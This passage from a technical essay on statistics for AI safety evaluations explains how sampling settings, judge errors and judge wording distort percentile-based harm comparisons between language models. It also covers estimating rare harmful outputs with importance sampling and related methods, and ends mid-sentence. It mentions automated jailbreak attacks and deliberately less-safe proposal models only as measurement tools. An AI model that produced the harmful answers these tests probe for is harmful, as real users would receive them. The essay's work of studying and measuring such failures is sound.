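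The published reversals are based on yes/no scores, so they must come from differences between prompts or from chance. Angell and colleagues write that "Llama-3.2-8B" gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B until the sample passed 1,000 responses per query. Their results table has no model of that name, and they probably mean Llama 3.1 8B. That model tied with Qwen under greedy decoding, but after 10,000 responses per query it had given harmful responses to 74.0% of queries, against Qwen's 63.9%. Llama 3.2 1B doesn't fit because it gave harmful responses to far more queries than Qwen from the start. If Llama 3.1 8B is the right model, it resembles model E, because its harmful answers were spread thinly over many queries while Qwen's were concentrated on fewer.

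Beyer and colleagues' example comes from requests altered by one of five automated attacks. With one response per prompt, Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 25% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B to 32%. With 50 responses per prompt, at least one was harmful for 73% of the prompts with Gemma and 65% with Llama. They attribute the change to Gemma's tendency to produce "rare, but severe outlier responses". The at-least-once rate supports "rare", in that Gemma's harmful answers were spread over more prompts, but not "severe", because it counts a score of 0.51 the same as a score of 1.

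The reversal is also fragile. It appeared under only one of the five attacks. Of the other four, Gemma did better than Llama at both sample sizes under one and worse at both under another, and the two models tied at one of the sizes under each of the remaining two. On plain requests, Gemma had the lower at-least-once rate at every sample size from one response to 1,000. The differences of seven and eight percentage points come from only 100 prompts. If the two models' results are treated as independent, each difference has a standard error of about six points, so chance could have produced either.

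Beyer and colleagues checked whether the judge's mistakes might explain their results. Two people graded 400 responses that the judge had scored 0.5 or higher. They agreed that 59% of the greedy responses were harmful, as were 54% of the responses that were the only apparent success in a batch. After correcting for these errors, Gemma still looked safer on one response, at 20% against 25%, and worse on 50, at 70% against 62%. The corrected single-response figures seem to assume that the judge was right about 79% of the time, not 59%. Using 59% would give about 15% and 19%, which leaves the order unchanged. The correction for 50 responses is less reliable because it appears to treat the judge's mistakes as independent. If the judge misclassified one answer to a prompt, it may well have misclassified similar answers to the same prompt, and the true rates over 50 responses would then be lower.

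## When sampling settings and judge errors distort a comparison

Suppose an evaluator reports a 95th percentile of 0.75 for one model and 0.25 for another. The second model may be safer, but the gap may also come from how the evaluator sampled or scored the responses. Sampling and scoring problems can also hide a real difference. Many of them affect means too, but a small change in how often high scores occur can move a high percentile much further than it moves the mean.

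### Unequal numbers of responses

Take two copies of the same model, which gives a harmful response 4% of the time on every prompt, and a judge that answers yes or no. The true 95th percentile is 0 for every prompt. An evaluator draws 20 responses per prompt from the first copy, finds the 95th percentile for each prompt and averages the results. The 19th of 20 sorted scores is 1 whenever at least two responses are harmful, which has probability

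1 − 0.96²⁰ − 20 × 0.04 × 0.96¹⁹ = 0.19.

The reported average for the first copy is therefore about 0.19. With 1,000 responses per prompt from the second copy, the 950th score is 1 only if at least 51 responses are harmful. The second copy's average is about 0.05, so the first looks nearly four times as bad.

Testing more prompts doesn't fix this, because every prompt's estimate has the same expected error. Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the first copy's average from 0.039 to 0.004, but the average settles on 0.19 instead of 0. With 100 prompts, the gap between the two copies is already three times its standard error, so it would be statistically significant in an ordinary test. The mean score doesn't have this bias, because its expected value is 0.04 for any number of responses.

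The bias also changes erratically with the sample size:

| Responses per prompt | Average 95th percentile, harm rate 4% | Average 95th percentile, harm rate 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 19 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| True value | 0 | 1 |

With 19 responses, the 95th percentile is the maximum, because the 18 lowest scores are only 94.7% of the scores. Losing one of 20 responses, perhaps because a program couldn't read the judge's answer, therefore raises the safer model's average 95th percentile from 0.19 to 0.54. That is worse than the more harmful model's 0.34 with all 20 responses. The default rule in R and NumPy avoids this jump by interpolating between scores. It gives about 0.21 for both 19 and 20 responses, although that value is also wrong.

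The simplest remedy is to use the same number of responses for both models. If one sample is larger, as in Gehman and colleagues' toxicity tests, the evaluator can repeatedly draw random subsets from it that match the smaller sample's size, then average the subsets' percentiles. Equal samples give identical models the same bias but don't remove it. With 20 responses each, the estimated percentiles for the models with harm rates of 4% and 6% average 0.19 and 0.34, although the true percentiles are 0 and 1.

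### Temperature

Larsen's experiment from the first section shows how much the sampling settings can matter. The table gives the share of prompts for which the judge's label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed between seeds:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 9.9% |
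| 0.7 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 12.6% |

Llama's labels were more stable than Qwen 3's at temperature 0.3 but less stable at temperature 1. An evaluator who tested at only one of these temperatures would have drawn a conclusion about the two models contradicted by the results at the other.

Labels were less stable at temperature 1, but full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that responses at high temperatures may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request, in which case the low figure would not indicate better safety. Many of the label changes involved partial compliance. With all temperatures pooled, the share of prompts with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

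Suppose that the first token decides whether a response refuses or complies. Lowering the temperature makes the more likely option even more likely, so it can either reduce or increase harm. If a model complies with 8% probability at temperature 1, this falls to 3% at 0.7, which moves its 95th percentile from 1 to 0 with a yes/no judge. But if it complies with 70% probability at temperature 1, this rises to 77% at 0.7.

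This can reverse a comparison. Model D from the previous section always gives a harmful response to 10% of the prompts and never to the rest, so temperature has no effect on it. Another invented model, F, has a 12% chance of complying with each prompt at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Mean harm, model D | Mean harm, model F | Average 95th percentile, model D | Average 95th percentile, model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
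| 1 | 10% | 12% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 10% | 5.5% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.8% | 0.10 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature changes the ranking under both summaries. The mean changes gradually, while F's percentile stays at its maximum until the harm rate drops below 5%, then falls straight to 0.

### Truncation

Truncation can exaggerate the difference between two models because it can remove a rare harmful response completely. Suppose one model starts a refusal with probability 0.96 and a harmful answer with probability 0.04. With top-p set to 0.95, the refusal token alone reaches the limit, so the harm rate drops from 4% to 0. If the other model's probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, top-p sampling keeps both tokens and the harm rate stays at 6%. The gap between the models grows from 2 percentage points to 6, and the first model appears to produce no harm at all.

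The rule applies again at every token, so a harmful response can't be sampled if it contains a discarded token. Losing these responses barely changes the mean when they are rare, but the first model's 99th percentile falls from 1 to 0. Truncation can also increase harm if the discarded tokens would have started refusals. Larsen switched off both top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most probable tokens), so the results show the effect of temperature without truncation.

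### Equal settings or deployed settings

An evaluator can test two models at the same settings or test each at the settings its developer uses in the product. For someone choosing between products, the deployed settings are better because they determine what users receive. If the product discards rare tokens, its users are protected from answers that require those tokens, at least until the developer changes the setting.

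Using the same sampling settings works well for a developer who wants to know whether further training has changed a model, but it is less neutral for comparing unrelated models. If a developer doubled all the scores a model assigns to its tokens, temperature 1 would behave as temperature 0.5 did before. The same temperature can therefore produce different amounts of randomness in different models.

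Sometimes equal settings aren't possible. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges by researchers at Meta and their colleagues, set the temperature to 0 where a model accepted the parameter and had to use the default elsewhere. Where users can choose the settings, as many developers' APIs allow, the evaluator should test several and report each result.

The instructions a model is given can affect its results, as temperature and truncation do. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, tested Gemma 3 1B with a one-sentence instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse dangerous requests. Removing the sentence raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 13.8% to 26.5% and reduced refusals of harmless requests from 19.6% to 11.6%. If only one model in a comparison has such an instruction, differences in the results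 reflect the instruction as well as the models.

### Randomness from the server

Even with identical settings, the same model can give different responses because computers round numbers, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰).

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch, which depends on traffic, can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The researchers asked a large Qwen 3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said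 "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses were the same.

That fix slows the server. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, an improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with its version. Higher numerical precision also helps. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 32-bit arithmetic largely removes the errors that 16-bit formats cause.

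Rounding matters most when more than one next token has a substantial probability. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models repeatedly and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Rounding should therefore have less effect on a prompt that the model almost always refuses than on one where refusing and complying are both likely.

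In an evaluation that samples at temperature 1, this extra variation is small compared with the randomness of sampling, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour harmful responses. It is a bigger problem for greedy decoding, where evaluators expect no variation. A change to the model or the server partway through a test is more worrying. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns users that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI also provides a "system_fingerprint" field to help them track changes. An evaluator who tests one model in March and the other in April can't separate a difference between models from a change in the service. Alternating requests to the two models over the same period avoids much of this problem.

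### Responses that are not independent

The formulas for margins of error assume independent responses. If a service stores its answers and reuses them when it receives the same prompt, 1,000 requests may yield only 50 independent draws, each returned 20 times. At a harm rate of 4%, the evaluator would calculate a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, but the true figure is 2.8.

Weaker dependence also matters. If responses come in groups of m and any two in a group have correlation r, the sample is worth about

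n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent responses for estimating a mean. With 1,000 responses in groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, that is only 345. The correlation might arise because the evaluator asked for several answers within one conversation, so that each answer influenced the next.

Repeated text can be a sign that samples are not independent, especially when long responses are identical at a high temperature. Short refusals often repeat by chance. The evaluator should start a new conversation for each request, turn off response caching and vary the seed.

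### Why a shared seed does not match two models

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that the sampler uses. Even if an evaluator uses the same seeds for two models to equalize the effect of chance, a random number that selects a refusal token from one model may select something quite different from the other, because the tokens have different probabilities or come in a different order. After the first difference, the models are continuing different texts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the seed "brittle" and says that it works only on exactly the same model. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeding controls the randomness of sampling, while differences in numerical calculation, such as rounding, need separate remedies.

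*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to sample from two models using the same random numbers. At each step, the evaluator draws one random number for every token in the vocabulary. For each model, the evaluator adds these numbers to the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. The models therefore tend to choose the same token when their probabilities are similar. The method doesn't change either model's distribution of responses, so each model's true percentile also stays the same.

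The method needs a shared vocabulary and access to the token probabilities. For very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, the method reduced the number of responses needed to compare average scores by up to 75%. For very different models, the scores were essentially uncorrelated and the method had no advantage. An evaluator comparing models from two companies should therefore treat their responses as independent, even if the seeds match.

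### Judge errors in the upper tail

Suppose a model always refuses, but the judge mistakenly gives 2% of the refusals a score of 1. The mean rises from 0 to 0.02, while the 99th percentile jumps from 0 to 1, the highest possible score. The 95th percentile stays at 0.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula for a yes/no judge. In terms of harm, if the true harm rate is p, the share of responses that the judge calls harmful is

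p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. The next table assumes a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

| True harm rate | Judged harm rate | True 95th percentile | Judged 95th percentile | True 99th percentile | Judged 99th percentile |
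|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 5.5% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6% | 7.3% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judge hides the difference between the 95th percentiles of the second and third models, but it shrinks the gap between their harm rates only slightly, from 2 percentage points to 1.8.

On a continuous scale, a judge's random errors raise a high percentile even if they cancel out in the mean. Suppose every response from two models deserves a score of 0.3, and the judge's errors are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for the other. Both models have a mean score of 0.3, but their 95th percentiles are 0.38 and 0.46.

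Judges seem to label some models' responses less consistently than others'. Larsen compared the labels that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave to identical responses. The labels disagreed for 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5. Qwen's label changed on 81 prompts at temperature 0, and on at least 9 of them the judge was the only cause. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to the inconsistency.

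A response's style can also affect a judge's verdict. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges a set of responses, along with paraphrases and translations meant to preserve their meaning. On advice in areas such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on whether a response was safe agreed across six languages only 80% of the time. GPT-4o mini's agreed 100% of the time, apparently because it gave every response the same verdict, so consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate. If one model explains its refusals at length and another refuses in a sentence, a judge may make more mistakes on one of them.

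An evaluator can correct a judged harm rate by having people label a sample of the same responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the sample to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Solving Fiedler's formula for p then gives

p = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the figures in the table, a judged rate of 5.5% becomes 4% after correction. To correct the 95th percentile, the evaluator has to correct the exceedance probability at each threshold, then find the lowest score that no more than 5% of responses exceed.

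When harm is rare, this correction needs many labels. If people check 200 harmless responses and find that the judge marked four as harmful, the estimated specificity is 98%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The corrected harm rate then has a standard error of at least 1.1 points, no matter how many responses the judge scores.

Estimating the judge's errors on one model and applying them to another is also risky, so each model needs its own set of human labels. Fiedler tested two judges on answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. The denominator in the correction is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology, it was 0.38 for Mistral Large's verdicts on Qwen's answers but 0.09 for its verdicts on Gemma's. Sharing the estimates between models produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. The judges were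 marking answers right or wrong, not grading harm, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

The judge's instructions can change the results more than many real differences between models do. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses under 12 sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or an overall verdict, and some also told the judge that it was a safety expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

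DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across versions of the judge prompt, although the responses being judged were the same. Most of that range came from wording alone, since two versions with the same structure and the same kind of expert role gave 13.3% and 33.3%.

A percentile can hide a large effect of the judge's instructions and exaggerate a small one. DeepSeek's harm rate varied by 24 percentage points but was above 5% under every version, so the 95th percentile of its 400 yes/no scores would always have been 1. GPT-4.1's harm rate moved only from 3.2% to 5.2%, but that would have been enough to change its 95th percentile from 0 to 1.

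Using the same instructions for every model doesn't guarantee the right order either. DeepSeek had the highest harm rate under all 12 versions of the instructions, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places. Their rates were 7.9% and 5.8% under one version, and 15.0% and 16.8% under another. Copyright requests caused much of the disagreement. Their harm rate varied by 39.6 points, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. Judges may reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so an evaluator could report copyright requests separately.

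Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows that the versions disagree but not which is most accurate. Repeating a comparison with several reasonable wordings would at least show whether the ranking depends on the wording.

### Checking only the worst responses

A high percentile depends on the highest scores, but having a person or a better judge recheck only those can make a correct percentile wrong. Suppose a yes/no judge scores harmful responses 1 and others 0, and 60 of 1,000 responses are harmful, so the true 95th percentile is 1. The judge catches 48 of the 60, misses 12 and wrongly flags 19 refusals. It has flagged 67 responses, or 6.7%, so the reported percentile is also 1. If a person then checks those 67 and clears the 19 refusals, only 48 flagged responses remain, or 4.8%, and the percentile falls to 0 because nobody checked the 12 that the judge missed.

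The check removed false alarms but could not find missed responses, so it could only lower the estimate. Beyer and colleagues' human check of high-scoring responses was one-sided in the same way. The problem is worse if the evaluator checks only the model with the surprising result, because only that model's score is reduced.

Evaluators should therefore also check a random sample of the low-scoring responses. In this example, a person who reads 200 of the 933 unflagged responses should expect to find two or three harmful ones. Scaling up by 933/200 gives an estimate of about 12 missed responses, with a standard error of about 7. This estimate is imprecise but not biased towards safety.

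Asking the same judge again is cheaper but fixes fewer errors. In *Jagged Judges*, nine leading models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when researchers repeated a question, added a random string to the instructions or reversed the order of two arguments. The researchers chose difficult cases, so the rates may be lower on clear refusals. If a judge makes random mistakes on 2% of its verdicts, a majority vote over five independent attempts reduces the error rate to less than 0.01%, but voting doesn't correct refusals that the judge misreads every time. The evaluator should also repeat the judging for every response, since repeating it only for high scores creates the same one-sided correction.

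### A sound comparison

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Before collecting data, choose the percentile, the rule for calculating it, the number of responses per prompt, the judge's exact instructions and a way to replace unreadable results.
2. Send the same prompts to both models, draw the same number of responses from each, and alternate between the models over the same period. Record the model versions, temperature, truncation, length limit and any standing instructions.
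3. Hide the models' names, mix their responses together and give them all to the same judge. Have people label a random sample from each model.
4. Calculate the percentile for each prompt and model, subtract one model's result from the other's, and average the differences over the prompts.
5. Draw a new set of prompts from the original set, with replacement, keeping both models' results for each prompt together. For each selected prompt, draw new sets of responses with replacement from each model's responses and recalculate the average difference. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

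A comparison of two models needs a confidence interval for the difference between their harm rates, because separate intervals are easy to misread. Suppose the models have estimated harm rates of 4% and 7%, each with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Their 95% intervals, 2% to 6% and 5% to 9%, overlap. But if the estimates are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 5.8 points, which excludes zero.

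Keeping the prompts paired makes the comparison more precise, because some requests are harder to refuse than others for both models. Wang separates the noise in a comparison into two parts, one from the choice of prompts and one from the randomness of responses. For the average difference in score over N prompts with n responses each, the variance is

(prompt variance + response variance / n) / N.

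More responses per prompt reduce only the noise from sampling responses. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% need to differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Pairing the models and averaging many responses per problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang studied tests of correctness, so the gain for harm scores may be different.

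Dherin and colleagues used part of this procedure. They drew five responses per prompt, had a judge label each one five times and took the majority verdict. They compared each new safety instruction with the original on the same prompts and seeds, and reported intervals for the differences. One new instruction reduced compliance with harmful requests by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 6.7. But they calculated this interval from the variation between five runs on the same 100 harmful prompts, so it covers the randomness of the responses but not the choice of prompts, and a different set of 100 could give a result outside it.

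Resampling both prompts and responses accounts for the noise from each, but it partly double-counts the response noise, because the measured differences between prompts already include some of it. The interval for a mean can be up to about 40% too wide if the prompts are all equally risky, but the excess is small if their risks differ a lot. Resampling can't remove the bias in a percentile estimated from a small sample, so 20 responses per prompt are too few for the 95th percentile, however many times the evaluator resamples them.

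Fixing the percentile in advance avoids the extra false alarms that come from testing several. If two models are equally safe and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 14%, even though each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%. An evaluator who wants to use all three percentiles should report all three results and widen the intervals to allow for the extra tests.

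## Estimating harm too rare to appear in the sample

A percentile computed from n responses gives almost no information about events rarer than 1 in n. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 10,000 responses. If users sent that prompt a million times a day, the model would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. An evaluator who draws 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and otherwise will estimate a harm rate of at least 0.1%, ten times the true rate. Choosing a more extreme percentile doesn't help, because the 99.99th percentile of 1,000 scores is the highest score in the sample.

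Drawing more responses works but soon becomes impractical. Estimating a small probability p with a standard error of ε takes about p/ε² responses. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth as large takes 10 million responses. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion event at the same relative precision.

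Researchers have tried two approaches that need fewer responses. In importance sampling, they draw responses from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the modification. This works if the modified model produces all the kinds of harmful answer that the original would. In tail fitting, they fit a curve to the highest scores in an ordinary sample and extend it, assuming that the unseen responses continue the same pattern.

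### How importance sampling works

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and let h(y) be 1 if the judge calls y harmful and 0 if not. The harm rate p is the sum of P(y)h(y) over all possible responses. Now take a second model, called the proposal, which gives response y with probability Q(y). Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(y) h(y) = Σ Q(y) × [P(y)/Q(y)] × h(y).

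The right-hand side is the average of h(y) × P(y)/Q(y) over responses from the proposal. The evaluator can therefore draw n responses from the proposal and calculate

(1/n) × Σ w(Yᵢ) h(Yᵢ), where w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).

The weight w(y) corrects for the difference in how often the proposal and the original give the response y. The evaluator can compute this weight exactly from the two models' token probabilities. If the proposal can produce every harmful response that the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is p.

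Here is an invented example with only three possible responses and a harm rate of 0.001:

| Response | Original model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0.5 | 1.998 |
| Harmful answer in English | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.49999 | 0.0016 |
| Harmful answer in French | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 20 |

With the balanced proposal, about 50 of 100 responses are harmful and each has a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001. Its standard error is 0.0001. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 responses to be as precise.

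The lopsided proposal gives harmful answers just as often, but almost never in French. In 99.9% of samples of 100, no French answer appears and the estimate is about 0.0008, which is 20% too low. In the remaining 0.1%, one French answer with a weight of 20 raises the estimate to about 0.2, or 200 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 0.0063, twice that of plain sampling with 100 responses.

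An evaluator who used the lopsided proposal would probably not notice that the estimate is wrong, because in a typical sample all the harmful answers have the same weight and the calculated standard error is only 0.00008. The resulting 95% confidence interval, roughly 0.0006 to 0.001, just misses the true value.

### When the variance explodes

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. If r is the share of the proposal's responses that are harmful, the variance is

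(p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where D measures how far the mix of harmful answers differs between the two models. (It is the chi-square divergence between them.) Both proposals in the example have r = 0.5, so the first term is 1. For the balanced proposal D is 0, because four-fifths of its harmful answers are in English, just as in the original. For the lopsided one D is about 2,000. Making harm more frequent reduces the first term but can greatly increase the second.

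Long responses make this worse because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If every token in a 100-token answer is only 5% more probable under the original model than under the proposal, the answer's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130.

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few weights dominate. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high when the proposal has missed a whole class of harmful answers, because answers that never appear contribute no weights. In the lopsided example, the effective sample size of the harmful answers would normally look perfect.

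One safeguard is to draw each response from the original model with probability 10% and from the proposal otherwise, then calculate the weights for this mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, so at worst the estimate is about as precise as plain sampling with a tenth as many responses. For the lopsided proposal, the largest weight falls from 20 to about 7, and the standard error falls from 0.0063 to 0.0037, which is still no better than plain sampling.

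### Estimates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five models and 313 requests that they had sampled 10,000 times each. They built proposals for each target model by modifying it to comply more often. They kept the proposals close to the original, partly by blending the modified model's token probabilities with the original's. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the proposal they expected to give the least variable estimates, then used that proposal for every request.

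Their estimates generally agreed with the results of brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses per request. They report estimating harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas a plain sample of that size would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to innocent questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

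The evidence is much stronger for probabilities around 1 in 100 than around 1 in 10,000, because the brute-force figures are uncertain. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.01%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which brute force found no harmful answer, so the comparison can't test the lowest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. The true figure may be that low, or the proposal may have missed the harmful answers that Phi-4 was most likely to give.

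The method requires access to the model's weights to build the proposal and to calculate the probability of each response. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside evaluators usually lack it for proprietary ones.

The judge's errors also bias the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in 1,000, an evaluator will estimate a true harm rate of 0.01% as about 0.11%, however many responses they draw. Importance sampling can make a wrongly flagged refusal more damaging in a small sample, because refusals have much larger weights than harmful answers. In the balanced example, one wrongly flagged refusal among 100 responses raises the estimate from 0.001 to 0.021, while one missed harmful answer lowers it by only 0.00002. Evaluators should therefore read any flagged response that has an unusually large weight.

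### A re-test with less rare harm

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, re-tested Angell and colleagues' method and proposed an alternative that samples only from the original model. The alternative, adapted from physical simulations, works as follows:

1. Start many responses at once and give them equal weights that add up to 1.
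2. Pause at intervals and group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in harm.
3. Copy some responses in the small groups and drop some in the large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same.
4. When the responses are finished, add up the weights of the harmful ones.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it less precise. The most accurate version uses the model's internal activations to form them.

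The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on requests from three categories. Each estimate is an average over five runs of 1,024 responses. The last column is the standard error that plain sampling would have had with the same number of responses.

| Category | Harm rate in 10,000 plain responses | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble | Standard error of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
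| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% | 0.22 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% | 0.27 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% | 0.07 points |

Angell and colleagues' method has errors of 31% to 129% of the reference rate. Plain sampling would probably have been more accurate than this method in all three categories, and more accurate than the weighted ensemble in the first two. But the harms in these categories are not very rare, so neither method could have improved much on plain sampling.

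The proposal also seems to have worked badly in this test. It gave harmful answers 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the time, about as rarely as the original model. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well importance sampling works with a good proposal, though they suggest that a good one can be hard to build.

Liu and colleagues also tested a rarer event, in which a very small model continues a children's story with toxic text. Its probability is about 1 in 80,000. Averaged over 40 runs, their best versions came within 5% of the reference. Single runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation more than one and a half times the probability. The gain over plain sampling was only about twofold.

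To find the 99.99th percentile by importance sampling, an evaluator estimates the probability of exceeding each score, then looks for the lowest score where it is 0.01% or less. This requires accurate estimates across a range of scores, but a proposal is usually built around one threshold. In another test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples. The true probability of exceeding the threshold rose from 0.0044% to 0.029%, but Angell and colleagues' method gave 0.012% because its proposal had rarely produced the milder responses that now counted. The weighted ensemble's estimates were within about 15% of the reference at this lower threshold.

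### Thirty times fewer responses, and other claims

Pernice and Aranguri report a larger reduction in sampling than Angell and colleagues, with "30× fewer rollouts" (sampled responses) than plain sampling. They create a series of models between the original and a less safe variant. They measure the compliance rate of the models in this series that comply often, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to the original model. If the rate fell from 10% to 1% over one stretch of the series, for example, they would expect 0.1% after another stretch of equal length.

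The figure of 30 measures something different from Angell and colleagues' 10 to 20. Pernice and Aranguri took HarmBench requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused all 100 times. They split these requests by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts, then tested how well each method separated the two groups. A method can rank requests correctly even if its probabilities are all wrong by a factor of ten, so the result doesn't show that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

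Their method beat importance sampling in this test, but their version of importance sampling drew responses directly from the less safe variant, without the adjustments Angell and colleagues used to reduce variance. The straight line is also an empirical pattern from one model, as they acknowledge. If the line bends before it reaches the original model, the estimate will be wrong, and drawing more responses from the intermediate models won't correct it.

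Yang and colleagues have the best evidence for very rare events, although the events they studied are not harmful answers. They trained proposals to make a chosen token appear in text from small models. Because a model assigns a probability to every token at each step, they could calculate the token's chance of appearing without waiting to see it, and check their estimates against that. For tokens with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, their method needed about 1,100 responses to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. With training the proposal included, their method was about 950 times as efficient as plain sampling.

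The method's efficiency gain shrank when the event could happen in more ways. For three tokens in any order, the method was more efficient overall for only the rarest of five combinations, which had a probability of about 4 in a million, and the gain was 11-fold. A harmful answer can take far more forms, which is a reason to expect smaller gains in safety evaluations.

Other researchers split a rare event into a chain of more common ones, an approach called multilevel splitting. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula. The probability of reaching a high score is the probability of reaching the first level, multiplied by the probability of reaching each later level from the one before it. Four steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a similar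 chain to models whose weights the evaluator can't see. The chain needs a score with intermediate levels, so a judge that outputs only yes or no is not enough.

### Fitting a curve to the highest scores

Tail fitting doesn't need the model's weights or a second model. In the usual method, called peaks over threshold, the evaluator picks a high threshold u, keeps only the scores above it, and records how far each one exceeds it. *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), which uses the method to evaluate search systems, summarises the theorem behind it. For nearly all continuous distributions, the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution more and more closely as the threshold rises. In terms of exceedance probabilities,

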